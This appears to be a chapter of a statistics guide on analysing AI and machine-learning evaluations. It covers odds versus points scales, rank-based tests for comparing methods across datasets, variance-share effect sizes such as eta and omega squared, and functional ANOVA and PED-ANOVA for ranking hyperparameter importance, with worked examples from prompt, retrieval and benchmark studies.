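| Benchmark | Old prompt | New prompt | Gain in points | Errors removed | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50 | 52 | 2 | 4 per cent | 1.08 |
| Easy | 97 | 99 | 2 | 67 per cent | 3.06 |

The prompt and the benchmark don't interact when the effect is measured in points, but they interact strongly when it is measured as the share of errors removed or in odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If the prompt instead multiplied the odds by 1.08 on both benchmarks, there would be no interaction in odds, but the easy benchmark would rise only from 97 to 97.2, and an analysis in points would show an interaction.

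The scale should depend on the question. A company that pays for every wrong answer should use points, since both changes avoid two errors per hundred questions. Odds are often better for predicting how a prompt will perform on a harder or easier benchmark, because they can't produce a forecast above 100 per cent.

Logistic regression analyses right-or-wrong answers on the odds scale. For the prompt team's grid, the model is

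ln(p / (1 − p)) = μ + template + examples + template × examples,

where p is the probability of a correct answer and the left-hand side is the log-odds. Worked examples raise the log-odds by 0.31 for templates 1 and 2 and by 0.15 for template 3, so the interaction remains. Between 70 and 77 per cent the two scales are nearly proportional. No rescaling that keeps the cell averages in order could undo template 3's fall from first place to last.

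Fitting this model to the team's 36,000 answers gives p = 0.009 for the interaction, compared with 0.035 from the F test. The logistic model calculates the noise with the binomial formula, whereas the F test estimates it from the data with 12 degrees of freedom. The formula is reasonable here because the residual variance matched the noise expected from question sampling. With the lower p-value, the interaction would be significant under Holm's procedure. But if the team had planned an F test and switched after seeing 0.035, it would be choosing its test based on the result, which makes false positives more likely.

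When runs share questions, the logistic model includes a random term b for each question, as the ordinary mixed model does. Keller and colleagues used this kind of model. Its effects are in log-odds and need converting back into percentage points. A rise of 0.3 in the log-odds raises a question's chance of success from 50 to 57 per cent, but from 95 to only 96 per cent, so the gain for the whole benchmark is the average of the gains on its questions.

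### Search engines on a curved scale

The same idea applies to scores such as average precision, which lie between 0 and 1 instead of being right or wrong. A generalized linear model uses a link function to convert the expected score to a scale on which effects add. Ordinary analysis of variance leaves the expected score unchanged, while the logit link takes its log-odds. Because the link applies to the expected score and not to individual scores, the model can include a search engine's score of 0 for finding nothing relevant, even though the log-odds of 0 are infinite.

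Faggioli (2022), in *Modelling and Explaining IR System Performance Towards Predictive Evaluation*, compared link functions on 110 search engines and 249 topics. The engines' average scores did not fall on a straight line, and the scores for a single engine were far from normal. With Tukey's correction, the ordinary model detected significant differences in average precision for 3,427 of the 5,995 pairs of engines. The logit link did so for 3,700, about 8 per cent more.

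The extra significant pairs could be false positives, so Faggioli also simulated 110 engines with known true differences. Of 3,450 real differences, the ordinary model detected 842 and the logit model 1,127, and neither reported a difference among the 2,545 equal pairs. A model with an exponential link detected 3,142 of the real differences but also reported 1,380 false ones. Because the simulation left out interactions between engines and topics, equal engines were easier to recognise than they are in practice.

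On a collection where eight engines scored close to zero, the logit link separated fewer pairs of engines than the ordinary model (976 against 1,210), because the log-odds of tiny averages are very uncertain. With those eight engines removed, it separated more (926 against 789). The ordinary analysis was therefore conservative rather than misleading, and the better model mainly added power.

### Comparing methods over many datasets

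Researchers who propose a learning algorithm often test it against several rivals on many datasets, with one score per method and dataset. The natural analysis is a repeated-measures ANOVA, in which the datasets are blocks, like the topics in the search-engine grids. Demšar's influential paper *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) advised against it. He considered non-normal scores a minor problem but worried more about sphericity, the assumption that the difference between two methods' scores varies across datasets by the same amount for every pair of methods. Nothing about learning algorithms or datasets guarantees this. He also doubted that a point of accuracy means the same on different problems. For these reasons, he recommended Friedman's test.

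That test ranks the k methods within each of N datasets, giving the best method rank 1, and compares the average ranks R:

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)² / 4].

Demšar's example uses 14 datasets to compare four versions of a decision-tree program: the default, two that each tune one setting, and one that tunes both. The score is AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates two classes. The average ranks were 3.14, 2.00, 2.89 and 1.96, which gives a χ² of 9.28. Demšar converted this to a less conservative F statistic of 3.69, above the threshold of 2.85. The follow-up Nemenyi test required average ranks to differ by at least 1.25, but the widest gap was 1.18, so the test could not identify which versions differed.

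A repeated-measures ANOVA on the same scores gives F = 4.4 (p = 0.009), and Tukey's test finds a significant difference between the fully tuned version and the default. The variation does differ across datasets, which was Demšar's concern. One dataset supplies about a third of the variation between methods within datasets, and another supplies none because all four versions scored 1.000. Dropping the first of these raises F to 4.9, so the result doesn't depend on it. Demšar cites Friedman's comparison of the two tests, which agreed at the 0.05 level on 50 of 56 problems.

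Critics of his advice have mostly objected to average ranks, which discard the size of the differences between scores. Rajabinasab and colleagues construct a case in which method A scores 0.95 to B's 0.50 on 20 datasets, and 0.94 to B's 0.95 on 20 others. Each method wins on half the datasets, so their average ranks are equal. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) gives a related example from TabArena, a leaderboard for predictions from tabular data, in which a model that placed sixth on every dataset could still have the best average rank.

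Average ranks also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, describe two algorithms tested on twenty datasets. On ten of them, the first scores 80 and the second 50, and on the other ten the scores are reversed. Compared alone, the two have equal average ranks. Adding three more algorithms moves their average ranks 1.5 apart, which exceeds the test's threshold of 1.4 for a significant difference.

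The pool can also hide a real difference. The threshold is proportional to √(k(k + 1) / 6N), so going from two methods to five makes it √5 times as large, even before any correction for multiple comparisons. If the three added methods always beat the original two, the gap between the original two stays the same. In a simulation of this case with 20 datasets, power fell from 0.94 to 0.046. On 54 real datasets, the test found a significant difference between the same two classifiers in seven of the ten possible pools of four.

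Benavoli and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Demšar had recommended for comparing two methods. It uses only the scores of the two methods being compared and ranks the absolute differences between them, so large differences count for more than small ones. On the constructed scores above, it finds a difference between A and B, with p of about 0.006. For the pair of real classifiers, p is 0.0002 in every pool.

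Whether a difference is significant after Holm's correction can still depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, showed this with published results on 108 datasets. Swapping one weaker competitor for another moved a method from behind a rival to ahead of it on average rank, and turned a non-significant Wilcoxon difference into a significant one. A researcher could get the same effect by including weakened versions of their own method. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues therefore report each pair separately and order the methods by a measure that doesn't depend on which other methods are included.

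Rajabinasab and colleagues instead multiply each rank by a weight that grows as a method's score approaches the worst on that dataset. This separates A from B in their example, where a third method scores 0.30 on every dataset. But the weights depend on the best and worst scores among the methods compared, so without the third method, the formula gives A and B the same score, 2.5, despite the 45-point wins.

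Pairwise comparisons may not produce a ranking. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on accuracy, speed and length of output, and counted one model as beating another if it ranked higher on most of these measures. On a formal logic test, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three measures. They found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks removes the cycles, but the order of two models then depends again on which others are included. Adding one weaker model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

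Counting wins can produce cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but comparing average scores cannot. If a point means roughly the same on every dataset, the most useful result is therefore the average gap with an interval, and the Wilcoxon test can check whether a few datasets drive it. If the datasets aren't comparable, the analyst has to use ranks. In that case, naming the pairs of interest and all the competitors before running anything limits how much the choice of competitors can affect the verdict.

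## Measuring the size of an effect

A raw difference measures an effect in the units of the score, such as five percentage points. A variance share is the fraction of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for. Researchers who use analysis of variance usually report a variance share because the software prints one. There are several versions of this share, and their values for the prompt team's templates range from under 1 per cent to 20 per cent.

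### One table, several shares

The simplest version is eta squared:

η² = SS_effect / SS_total,

where SS is a sum of squares. In the team's table, the template has a sum of squares of 3 out of a total of 136.5, so its eta squared is 0.022. Worked examples have 112.5, which gives 0.82.

Some of the template's 3 is noise. Even if the three templates were equally good, their averages over a few runs would differ a little. Each degree of freedom picks up one residual mean square on average, which is 1 here, so noise alone would give the template a sum of squares of about 2. Omega squared subtracts that amount:

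ω² = (SS_effect − df_effect × MS_residual) / (SS_total + MS_residual).

The total slightly understates the variation because it measures distances from the sample's own average, and the extra term in the denominator corrects for this. For the template, omega squared is (3 − 2) / 137.5 = 0.007.

Partial eta squared leaves the other factors out of the denominator:

partial η² = SS_effect / (SS_effect + SS_residual).

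The template's partial eta squared is 3 / (3 + 12) = 0.20, nine times its eta squared. The denominator leaves out the 112.5 for worked examples and the 9 for the interaction, so the template's effect is compared only with noise. Partial omega squared corrects partial eta squared for chance. Its numerator is the same as for omega squared, and its denominator is SS_effect + (N − df_effect) × MS_residual, where N is the total number of scores. For the template, it is 1 / 19 = 0.05.

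Cohen's f, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the standard deviation of the group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. It is a ratio and can exceed 1. Analysts usually calculate it from partial eta squared:

f = √(partial η² / (1 − partial η²)).

This gives 0.5 for the template. Starting from partial omega squared instead gives 0.24.

| Source | η² | ω² | Partial η² | Partial ω² | Cohen's f |
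|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Worked examples | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3.06 |
| Template × examples | 0.066 | 0.051 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.87 |

The eta squared values and the residual's share of 0.088 add up to 1. The partial values add up to 1.53, because each has its own denominator, so they aren't shares of the same total. Pierce, Block and Aguinis (2004), in *Cautionary Note on Reporting Eta-Squared Values from Multifactor ANOVA Designs*, used the fact that eta squared values can't add up to more than 1 to catch mistakes in psychology journals. One article reported eta squared values of 0.46 and 0.85 for two factors, which together would explain 131 per cent of the variation. These were mislabelled partial values, and when Pierce and colleagues rebuilt the table, the 0.46 became 0.11. This mistake is usually impossible to spot, since most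 sets of partial values don't add up to more than 1, so a report should say which version it uses and give the full table.

### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often call a share of variance of 0.01 small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. By that scale, the template's eta squared of 0.022 is small and its partial eta squared of 0.20 is large, although the templates' average scores differ by at most one point and the F test gave p = 0.26.

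Cohen (1988) set the thresholds in terms of f, at 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40. The matching share of variance is f² / (1 + f²), which gives 0.0099, 0.0588 and 0.1379, or 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14 after rounding. With two equal groups, f is half of Cohen's d, so the same thresholds correspond to gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations between the group averages. Because f compares the spread of the group averages with the variation within groups, the thresholds apply to partial eta squared, as Lakens (2015) points out. In a design with one factor, eta squared and partial eta squared are equal, which is probably why people mix them up.

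Cohen meant these thresholds for effects in the behavioural sciences, and for researchers who had no better benchmark. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that he acknowledged they were arbitrary. They don't suit even all of psychology, since one survey of social psychology, according to *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions*, put small, medium and large effects at a d of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65, somewhat below Cohen's values.

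Researchers who evaluate computer systems have used the scale anyway. Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, asked crowd workers to rate answers from a conversational search system and classified each factor's omega squared as small, medium or large using the same cut-offs. Their scores were at least human ratings, as in much of the research Cohen had in mind.

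The thresholds fit benchmark scores less well. In a psychology experiment, the variation within groups comes mostly from differences between people, which the researcher can't remove. In the prompt team's experiment it comes mostly from which questions each run drew, and the team can shrink it by asking more questions. With 8,000 questions per run instead of 2,000, the noise would halve and the residual sum of squares would fall from 12 to about 3. If the averages stayed the same, the template's partial eta squared would still rise from 0.20 to 0.50.

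### Shares that exceed zero by chance

Eta squared is never negative, and it is zero only if all the group averages are exactly equal. Sample averages almost always differ a little by chance, and *Demystifying Omega Squared* (Kroes and Finley, 2023) explains that eta squared counts those chance differences as part of the effect. If no factor made any difference, each of the 17 degrees of freedom in the team's experiment would account for a seventeenth of the variation on average. The template has two degrees of freedom, so its eta squared would average about 0.12.

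Noise inflates partial eta squared more because its denominator is smaller. With 2 degrees of freedom for the template and 12 for the residual, its average under pure noise is 2 / 14 = 0.143. Three equally good templates would therefore show a "large" effect on average, and would exceed the 0.14 threshold in about 40 per cent of experiments. They would exceed the observed 0.20 in 26 per cent of experiments, which is the p-value from the F test. For a given number of runs and levels, partial eta squared contains the same information as F, so it can't provide independent evidence of whether the effect is real.

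The bias shrinks slowly as the number of runs grows. Lakens simulated experiments with four groups of 20 and a true share of variance of 0.0588, a medium effect, and found an average eta squared of 0.094. A researcher who used that average to plan a follow-up would recruit 112 participants instead of the 180 needed for 80 per cent power, and the study would have only 57 per cent power.

Omega squared and epsilon squared both remove most of this bias. They make the same subtraction, but epsilon squared divides by the uncorrected total. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) recommended partial or generalized eta squared because the difference from omega squared was typically small and omega squared is hard to calculate for complex designs. Two years later, Lakens argued that researchers should stop using eta squared, which is better advice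 for an evaluation with three runs per cell.

When F is below 1, the subtraction makes omega squared negative. Lakens prefers to report the negative estimate even though the true share can't be negative, because replacing negative estimates with zero would bias the average of several studies upwards.

Correcting the bias does not make an estimate precise. The usual 90 per cent interval for the template's partial eta squared, calculated from the distribution that F follows when an effect exists, runs from 0 to about 0.37, which is from no effect to well past "large". Statisticians also don't fully understand how reliable such intervals are, according to *Confidence Intervals for Effect Sizes in ANOVA* (Abeykoonge, 2026), a thesis that compares ways of calculating them.

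An analyst can also simulate how large a share noise alone would produce. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, did this for SAEBench, a suite of metrics that researchers use to decide which version of a sparse autoencoder is best. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into simpler features. Chanin trained four variants that differed in one setting, each from three seeds, and scored every run at nine points in training, which gave each metric 108 scores. The variant share was the variance between the four variants' averages, divided by the sum of that variance, the variance between seeds and the variance between the nine snapshots of a run. It is similar but not identical to eta squared.

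Chanin then replaced the scores with random numbers 5,000 times. The variant share exceeded 0.05 in about 21 per cent of these simulations, 0.10 in about 2 per cent and 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand. Even with 108 scores, chance alone often produced a share of nearly "medium" size. Chanin took a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a metric could tell the variants apart. Of the 34 metrics, 7 exceeded that threshold and another 12 fell between 0.10 and 0.20.

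Even the 0.20 threshold is too low for some metrics, because the simulated scores were independent and the real ones were not. Nine snapshots of one training run share a seed, so a lucky seed raises all nine scores. One of the seven metrics that passed, a test of whether an autoencoder separates related facts, had a variant share of 0.25, but seeds accounted for 0.26. If the 12 training runs are the units of analysis, the F ratio for the variants is 3 × 0.25 / 0.26, or about 2.9 on 3 and 8 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.10. Two others, both from a test that predicts properties of a text from a few features, have F ratios above 8 and p below 0.01 by the same calculation.

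### How the design changes the share

A variance share describes a factor within one experiment. Suppose the team had compared zero worked examples with one, rather than zero with five, and the one example had added a single point on average. If nothing else changed, the share for worked examples would fall from 0.82 to 0.16 because the gap between its levels would be smaller. The template's share would rise from 0.02 to 0.11 because the total variation would be smaller, even though the templates would have performed as before.

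Dropping a factor can change the results even more. If the team had done only the nine runs without examples, the templates would have averaged 70, 71 and 72.

| Experiment | Template η² | Template partial η² | Widest gap between template averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 0.022 | 0.20 | 1 point |
| Full grid, one example instead of five | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1 point |
| Full grid, four times as many questions | 0.024 | 0.50 | 1 point |
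| Only the runs without examples | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 points |

Bakeman notes that an eta squared for factor A from a one-factor experiment may not be comparable with one from an experiment that also varied factor B. Partial eta squared is the usual remedy, since it removes the other factors from the denominator. In the table, it holds steady between the first two rows but changes when the noise changes. It also changes in the last row, because the templates differ more without examples than they do on average.

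Blocking also changes partial eta squared. In the earlier example of four questions and two prompts, the prompts differed by one point out of ten. If the analysis ignores the questions, the partial eta squared for the prompt is 2 / 48 = 0.04. If the questions have their own row, the same scores give 2 / 3 = 0.67. The larger figure reflects how consistent the gap is from question to question, and the smaller one reflects how the gap compares with the spread of scores on the benchmark. Similarly, among Ferro and Silvello's 400 search engines, the choice of engine accounted for 4 per cent of all the variation, but for 29 per cent of what remained after removing the differences between topics.

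For comparisons between studies, Lakens recommends a third version, generalized eta squared, which removes other manipulated factors from the denominator but keeps the variation between subjects. If we treat questions as the subjects, its value for the two prompts is 0.04 whether or not the analysis blocks on questions. The value still depends on the benchmark, since questions of about equal difficulty would make it larger.

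The size of an effect also depends on which levels are compared, as Ferro's n-grams showed. Chanin scored a second set of four autoencoders, chosen to be very different from one another. On one metric, which checks whether deleting a few features removes a misleading association, the spread between these autoencoders was at least 3.5 times the noise between snapshots. In the first set, where the four variants were similar, the same metric had a variant share of only 0.09. Chanin trained each autoencoder in the second set only once, so part of that spread is due to seeds. Still, a metric that can separate two different architectures may be useless for choosing between two versions of the same one, which researchers more often need to do.

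### Points for decisions, shares for comparisons

The raw difference avoids most of these problems. Five worked examples raise the model's accuracy by 5 points, with a standard error of 0.47 and a 95 per cent interval from 4.0 to 6.0. These figures do not depend on the size of the template effect or the number of other factors in the grid, though they still depend on which templates the team averaged over. Asking more questions would raise the partial eta squared, but it would only narrow the interval around the 5-point difference, not systematically increase the difference itself.

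Template 2 beat template 1, the lowest scorer, by 1 point, with an interval from −0.3 to 2.3. The gap could therefore be anywhere from zero to more than the team's two-point margin, a range that the values 0.022 and 0.20 don't convey. The Tukey interval, which accounts for picking out the widest of three gaps, runs from −0.5 to 2.5.

To choose a prompt, a team needs the difference in points, which it can weigh against the cost of longer prompts. It can't do that with a fraction of variance. A variance share also doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. The share for worked examples would still be 0.82 if the examples had lowered accuracy by 5 points. And a small share can correspond to a useful difference, as with Ferro's search engines. For a service that answers a million questions a day, one extra point of accuracy means 10,000 more correct answers a day, whatever fraction of the variation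 between runs it explains.

Shares of variance are more useful when no single difference summarises the factor or when the scores have different units. Ferro compared 16 retrieval models, which gives 120 pairwise differences, and one share can summarise them all. In *Measuring the Measuring Tools*, Kour, Ackerman and colleagues (2022) compared eight measures of how far apart two collections of text are. Some of these measures run from 0 to 1 and others have no fixed range, so their scores are in different units. The researchers mixed sentences from two sources, changing the proportions step by step, so that they knew which collections were more alike. A good measure should give similar distances to all pairs of collections that are the same number of steps apart, and different distances to pairs that are different numbers of steps apart.

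They treated the number of steps as the factor and calculated omega squared for each measure. An F test would not have helped, because they expected it to be significant for any reasonable measure. The share of variance is more useful here because it describes how cleanly a measure separates the steps. All the measures were tested with the same design, so the denominators are comparable.

Shares of variance are similarly useful within one experiment, where all the factors have the same total and an experimenter can compare their shares to decide which to study further. The next section extends this idea from a grid to a whole space of hyperparameter settings.

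### Ranking the factors in a pathology benchmark

*How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* used omega squared in this way. A scanned tissue slide is too large for a language model to process whole, so evaluators cut it into square patches and show the model a sample. The model either saw all the patches in one call or judged each patch in a separate call, with the majority answer taken as the result. The researchers combined these two methods with four patch sizes, three magnifications and three patch counts, for 72 configurations. They ran all 72 on GPT-5 with 100 slides, 20 from each of five benchmarks, and calculated the shares separately for each benchmark.

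The researchers acknowledged that the scores were not independent. Every configuration used the same slides, and the majority votes for 10 and 20 patches reused answers from the run with 30. They therefore used omega squared only to compare the relative importance of the factors, and drew no conclusions about significance. Reused answers can distort omega squared values as well as p-values, because they make the scores for neighbouring patch counts more alike than scores from separate runs would be.

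How the patches were presented had the largest effect that was consistent across benchmarks, so the researchers tested it alone on all 934 questions, using the patch settings from earlier studies. Showing all the patches in one call beat the majority vote on every benchmark.

| Task | Gain from one joint call, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Naming the organ | 5.64 |
| Naming the type of cancer | 8.65 |
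| Grading prostate cancer | 5.67 |
| General questions about slides | 2.06 |
| Questions written by pathologists | 12.50 |

These gains are more informative than the shares that led to them, but some are better supported than others. The 2.06-point gain is four more correct answers out of 194. The 12.50-point gain is 16 more out of 128, but another table in the same paper casts doubt on it. That table gives the one-call setting 39.1 per cent on the pathologists' questions, the same score the paper reports elsewhere for the majority vote, which would mean no gain. The general questions have the same problem. The figures for organs and cancer types agree across the tables.

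The factor that ranked first did not give the largest gain. Once the researchers had settled on one joint call, they varied only the size, magnification and number of patches. Patch size and magnification then accounted for most of the variance that the factors explained. The shares had to change, because the factor that had ranked first no longer varied. Moving from the old patch settings to fewer, larger patches at lower magnification raised GPT-5's accuracy by a further 19.1 points on organs and 15.7 on cancer types, two to three times the gain from the joint call. The researchers chose those settings partly from the same questions, which inflates these gains. On a new set of cancer slides, the gain was 3.8 points for GPT-5 and 23.4 for Gemini 3 Flash.

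### A large share for a component best left out

*RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (Ran, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a contest for systems that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. Before the contest, the team from RMIT University in Melbourne tested 96 configurations on 100 questions, and a language model graded each answer. The configurations varied six components. Question augmentation, which rewrites or splits the user's question to produce extra search queries, had three levels, including no augmentation. The other five components had two levels each.

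Question augmentation had an F of 125.7 and a partial omega squared of 0.757, far above Cohen's threshold for a large effect. Ran and colleagues called it the most influential component. But partial omega squared measures only how much the choice among levels mattered, and the team had to compare the averages to find that the best of the three levels was no augmentation.

The differences between those averages were small. If the outcome was the average relevance score, which the team used to rank its configurations, the sum of squares of 0.3193 implies that the best and worst levels were between 0.12 and 0.14 apart on a scale from −1 to 2. The share of the variation is large because the residual standard deviation was only about 0.036. Every configuration answered the same questions, so differences in question difficulty did not add to the residual variation.

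The 0.757 is also slightly too high. It matches a shortcut that calculates omega squared from F and its degrees of freedom alone, which Lakens restricts to designs with one factor. The formula for several factors, which also uses the total number of scores, gives

2 × (125.7 − 1) / (2 × (125.7 − 1) + 96) = 0.72.

The correction changes nothing of substance here, but the shortcut's error grows when other factors use up many of the degrees of freedom.

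Several other components and interactions had negative values, the lowest being −0.02. Ran and colleagues interpreted these as showing no effect. But a negative value means only that the averages differed by less than noise would typically produce, which can easily happen when the true effect is small.

The analysis also found an interaction (p = 0.03) between two components that had no significant effect on their own, the prompt for generating query variants (p = 0.13) and the retrieval method (p = 0.18). This can happen when opposite effects cancel in the average, as they nearly did for the team's templates. But the evidence for this interaction is weak. The table contains 14 tests, and under Holm's procedure the interaction would have needed a p-value below 0.004. Its sum of squares corresponds to a shift of about 0.008 points in each combination's average on the same relevance scale.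 A third of the configurations also generated no query variants, so the prompt could not affect them.

Because of the large share, the team focused its remaining time on question augmentation. It tried a new option, in which the model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system searches for documents that resemble it. On 100 questions, the new and old versions both had an average relevance of 1.75. The new one was better on 8 questions, worse on 7 and tied on 85. The team entered the new version and won, but the win is no evidence that the hypothetical answers helped, since the two versions scored the same in testing.

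## Finding the influential settings in a hyperparameter search

Like the prompt team, experimenters who tune a model's training must decide which factors to study further, but on a much larger scale. The hyperparameters might include the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model; the batch size, which is the number of examples in each step; and the size of the network. With nine hyperparameters at five values each, a full grid would need almost two million runs, so teams run a few hundred combinations that a search program picks. Random search draws them at random, while Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next combination, which tends to concentrate the runs where scores are high.

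An ordinary analysis of variance doesn't suit the log of a hyperparameter search, because most combinations of settings were never run and the rest were usually run only once, leaving no repeats from which to estimate the noise. Functional ANOVA handles the untried combinations by fitting a model that predicts the score of any combination, then splitting the variance of the predictions. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, showed how to do this exactly and quickly with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

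### Splitting the variance of a fitted function

The first step is to fit the forest to the logged runs. Each tree cuts the space of settings into boxes and predicts one score for each box. Each logged score often covers only one portion of the data, and not every combination of settings runs on every portion. Hutter and colleagues therefore fit one forest that predicts the score of each combination on each portion, average those predictions over the portions, and fit a second forest to the averages.

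The second step is to calculate marginals. The marginal of a hyperparameter value is the average prediction at that value over every combination of the other hyperparameters. Averaging over millions of combinations one by one would be slow, but a tree predicts a single score for each box, so we can multiply each box's score by the fraction of those combinations that fall in it and add the results. Suppose a search covers two model sizes and three learning rates, and a tree has three boxes. It predicts 11 per cent accuracy at the high learning rate for either size, and at the other two rates it predicts 90.5 for a small model and 92.5 for a large one. The marginal for the small model is 1/3 × 11 + 2/3 × 90.5 = 64.0, and for the large model it is 65.3.

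The third step splits the variance. The effect of one hyperparameter value is its marginal minus the overall average. For a pair of values, the joint effect is

joint marginal − effect of the first − effect of the second − overall average,

which is the calculation the prompt team used for its interaction. Larger groups follow the same pattern. The share of a hyperparameter, or of a group, is

F = V_group / V,

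where V_group is the average squared effect over all the group's values and V is the total variance of the predictions. The shares of all the single and joint effects add up to one. For the prompt team's six cell averages, the shares would be 90.4 per cent for worked examples, 7.2 for the interaction and 2.4 for the template. These are slightly larger than the eta squared values because there is no residual row.

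Hutter and colleagues found that a few hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation in performance, even when there were very many. They calculated each hyperparameter's share of the variation separately for each tree, then reported the average and standard deviation across trees. The standard deviation measures how much the shares vary between trees, but it is not a p-value. Like eta squared, the shares include chance variation, so a useless hyperparameter gets a positive share whenever some trees split on it. To see how large a share chance alone produces, an analyst can shuffle the scores among the combinations and repeat the analysis many times, much as Chanin did with random numbers for autoencoder metrics.

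The forest's predictions are also least reliable where the search made few runs. A marginal weights every part of the space equally, so if Bayesian optimisation has mostly avoided the poor regions, unreliable predictions for those regions can still make up much of the average.

Garouani and Barhrhouj (2025), in *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis*, object that functional ANOVA doesn't show whether to raise or lower a hyperparameter. That is true of the variance shares, since the effects are squared, but the marginals from the second step do show a direction, so an analyst should plot both. The value with the best marginal is the best on average over all settings of the other hyperparameters, including bad ones, so it may not be the best value for a well-tuned model. Garouani and Barhrhouj also describe the method as assuming that effects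 add, but that limitation applies only if the analyst ignores the joint effects.

### One learning rate that fails

Suppose the search over two model sizes and three learning rates produced these accuracies, and the forest reproduces them exactly.

| Model | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90 | 91 | 10 |
| Large | 92 | 93 | 12 |

The mean scores for the three learning rates are 91, 92 and 11, with a variance of 1,440. The mean scores for the two model sizes are 63.7 and 65.7, with a variance of 1. The two settings do not interact, so learning rate accounts for 99.9 per cent of the total variance and model size for 0.1 per cent.

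Training fails at the high learning rate, and any team would discard that rate after one run. Without it, the mean scores for the remaining learning rates are 91 and 92, with a variance of 0.25, while the variance for model size is still 1. The learning rate now accounts for 20 per cent of the variance and model size for 80 per cent. Both analyses are correct for the range they cover, but only the second helps a team choosing among settings that work. Eta squared depends on the chosen levels in the same way, and the problem is worse in a search because people deliberately choose wide ranges.

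Klein and Hutter (2019), in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, found failures of this kind in a real grid. They trained a small neural network with all 62,208 combinations of nine hyperparameters, four times each, on four prediction tasks. Because they had the full grid, they could calculate the marginals directly, without a forest. On the protein structure task, the initial learning rate had the largest share over the whole grid, but every hyperparameter's share was very small. A few combinations had errors far above the rest, and these failures happened only when several hyperparameters took particular values together. Most of the variance therefore belonged to joint effects of three or more hyperparameters, which took too much computation to calculate. So failures can inflate one hyperparameter's share, as in the constructed grid, or shrink every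 individual share, depending on what causes them.

When Klein and Hutter repeated the analysis on the best 10 per cent and the best 1 per cent of combinations, other hyperparameters became important too. They also started from the best combination and changed one setting at a time. Doubling the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 raised the error by only 0.7 per cent, but switching the first layer's activation function (the formula that turns a unit's input into its output) raised it by 40 per cent. This check covers only small changes to one combination, but a team would consider such changes late in a project.

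### Importance among the best settings

Restricting the analysis to good settings is hard. Hutter and colleagues suggested replacing every score worse than a threshold with the threshold. In the constructed grid with a threshold of 90, both scores at the high learning rate become 90. The learning rate then accounts for 50 per cent of the variance, model size for 33 per cent, and a new interaction between them for 17 per cent. The failed learning rate no longer dominates, but every average still includes its replaced scores.

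Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023), in *PED-ANOVA*, criticised this approach as biased towards unimportant regions and proposed an alternative that uses only the good settings. The analyst picks two groups, such as the best 10 per cent and the best 1 per cent of combinations, and compares how often each value of a hyperparameter occurs in them. If the value frequencies are the same in both groups, the hyperparameter doesn't help to explain why some good combinations are better than others. The measure of the difference is the Pearson divergence,

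D = Σ q × (p / q − 1)²,

where q is the frequency of a value in the larger group, p is its frequency in the smaller one, and the sum runs over all the values. Suppose half of the best 10 per cent use a certain option, and nine tenths of the best 1 per cent do. Then D = 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64. An option used by half of each group would have a D of zero. Watanabe and colleagues prove that D, multiplied by a constant that is the same for every hyperparameter, equals the variance that the hyperparameter accounts for when the score is simply whether a combination belongs to the smaller group. Dividing each hyperparameter's value by the sum of all of them gives its importance.

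They applied both methods to a benchmark in which a fitted model predicts the accuracy of image classifiers for about 41 million combinations of settings. Functional ANOVA was too slow to run on all of them, so they ran it on 10,000. The table gives the importance of four settings in per cent.

| Setting | Functional ANOVA, whole space | PED-ANOVA, best 10 per cent against whole space | PED-ANOVA, best 1 per cent against best 10 per cent |
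|---|---|---|---|
| Third operation in the network's building block | 64.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Network width | 1.6 | 60.2 | 9.1 |
| Random changes to training images | 0.0 | 4.3 | 28.3 |
| Learning rate | 1.4 | 9.1 | 4.1 |

The third operation accounted for most of the variation over the whole space, but its options were spread evenly among the best 1 per cent of combinations, so choosing it well did not make a classifier excellent. Width mattered a great deal for reaching the best 10 per cent, but much less after that because most combinations in that group already had the greatest width. Its low figure in the last column therefore doesn't mean that a team can change the width freely. Watanabe and colleagues advise dropping a hyperparameter from a search only if its importance is low both over the whole space and among the best settings.

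PED-ANOVA is also fast. It took less than a second for 100,000 combinations, whereas the functional ANOVA in Optuna, a program for running hyperparameter searches, would have taken more than a week by the PED-ANOVA paper's estimate. But PED-ANOVA ignores how large the differences between scores are, so it gives the same importances whether the best 1 per cent beat the rest of the best 10 per cent by three points or by three hundredths of a point. It also leaves interactions out of the total, so its percentages are not shares of all the variance.

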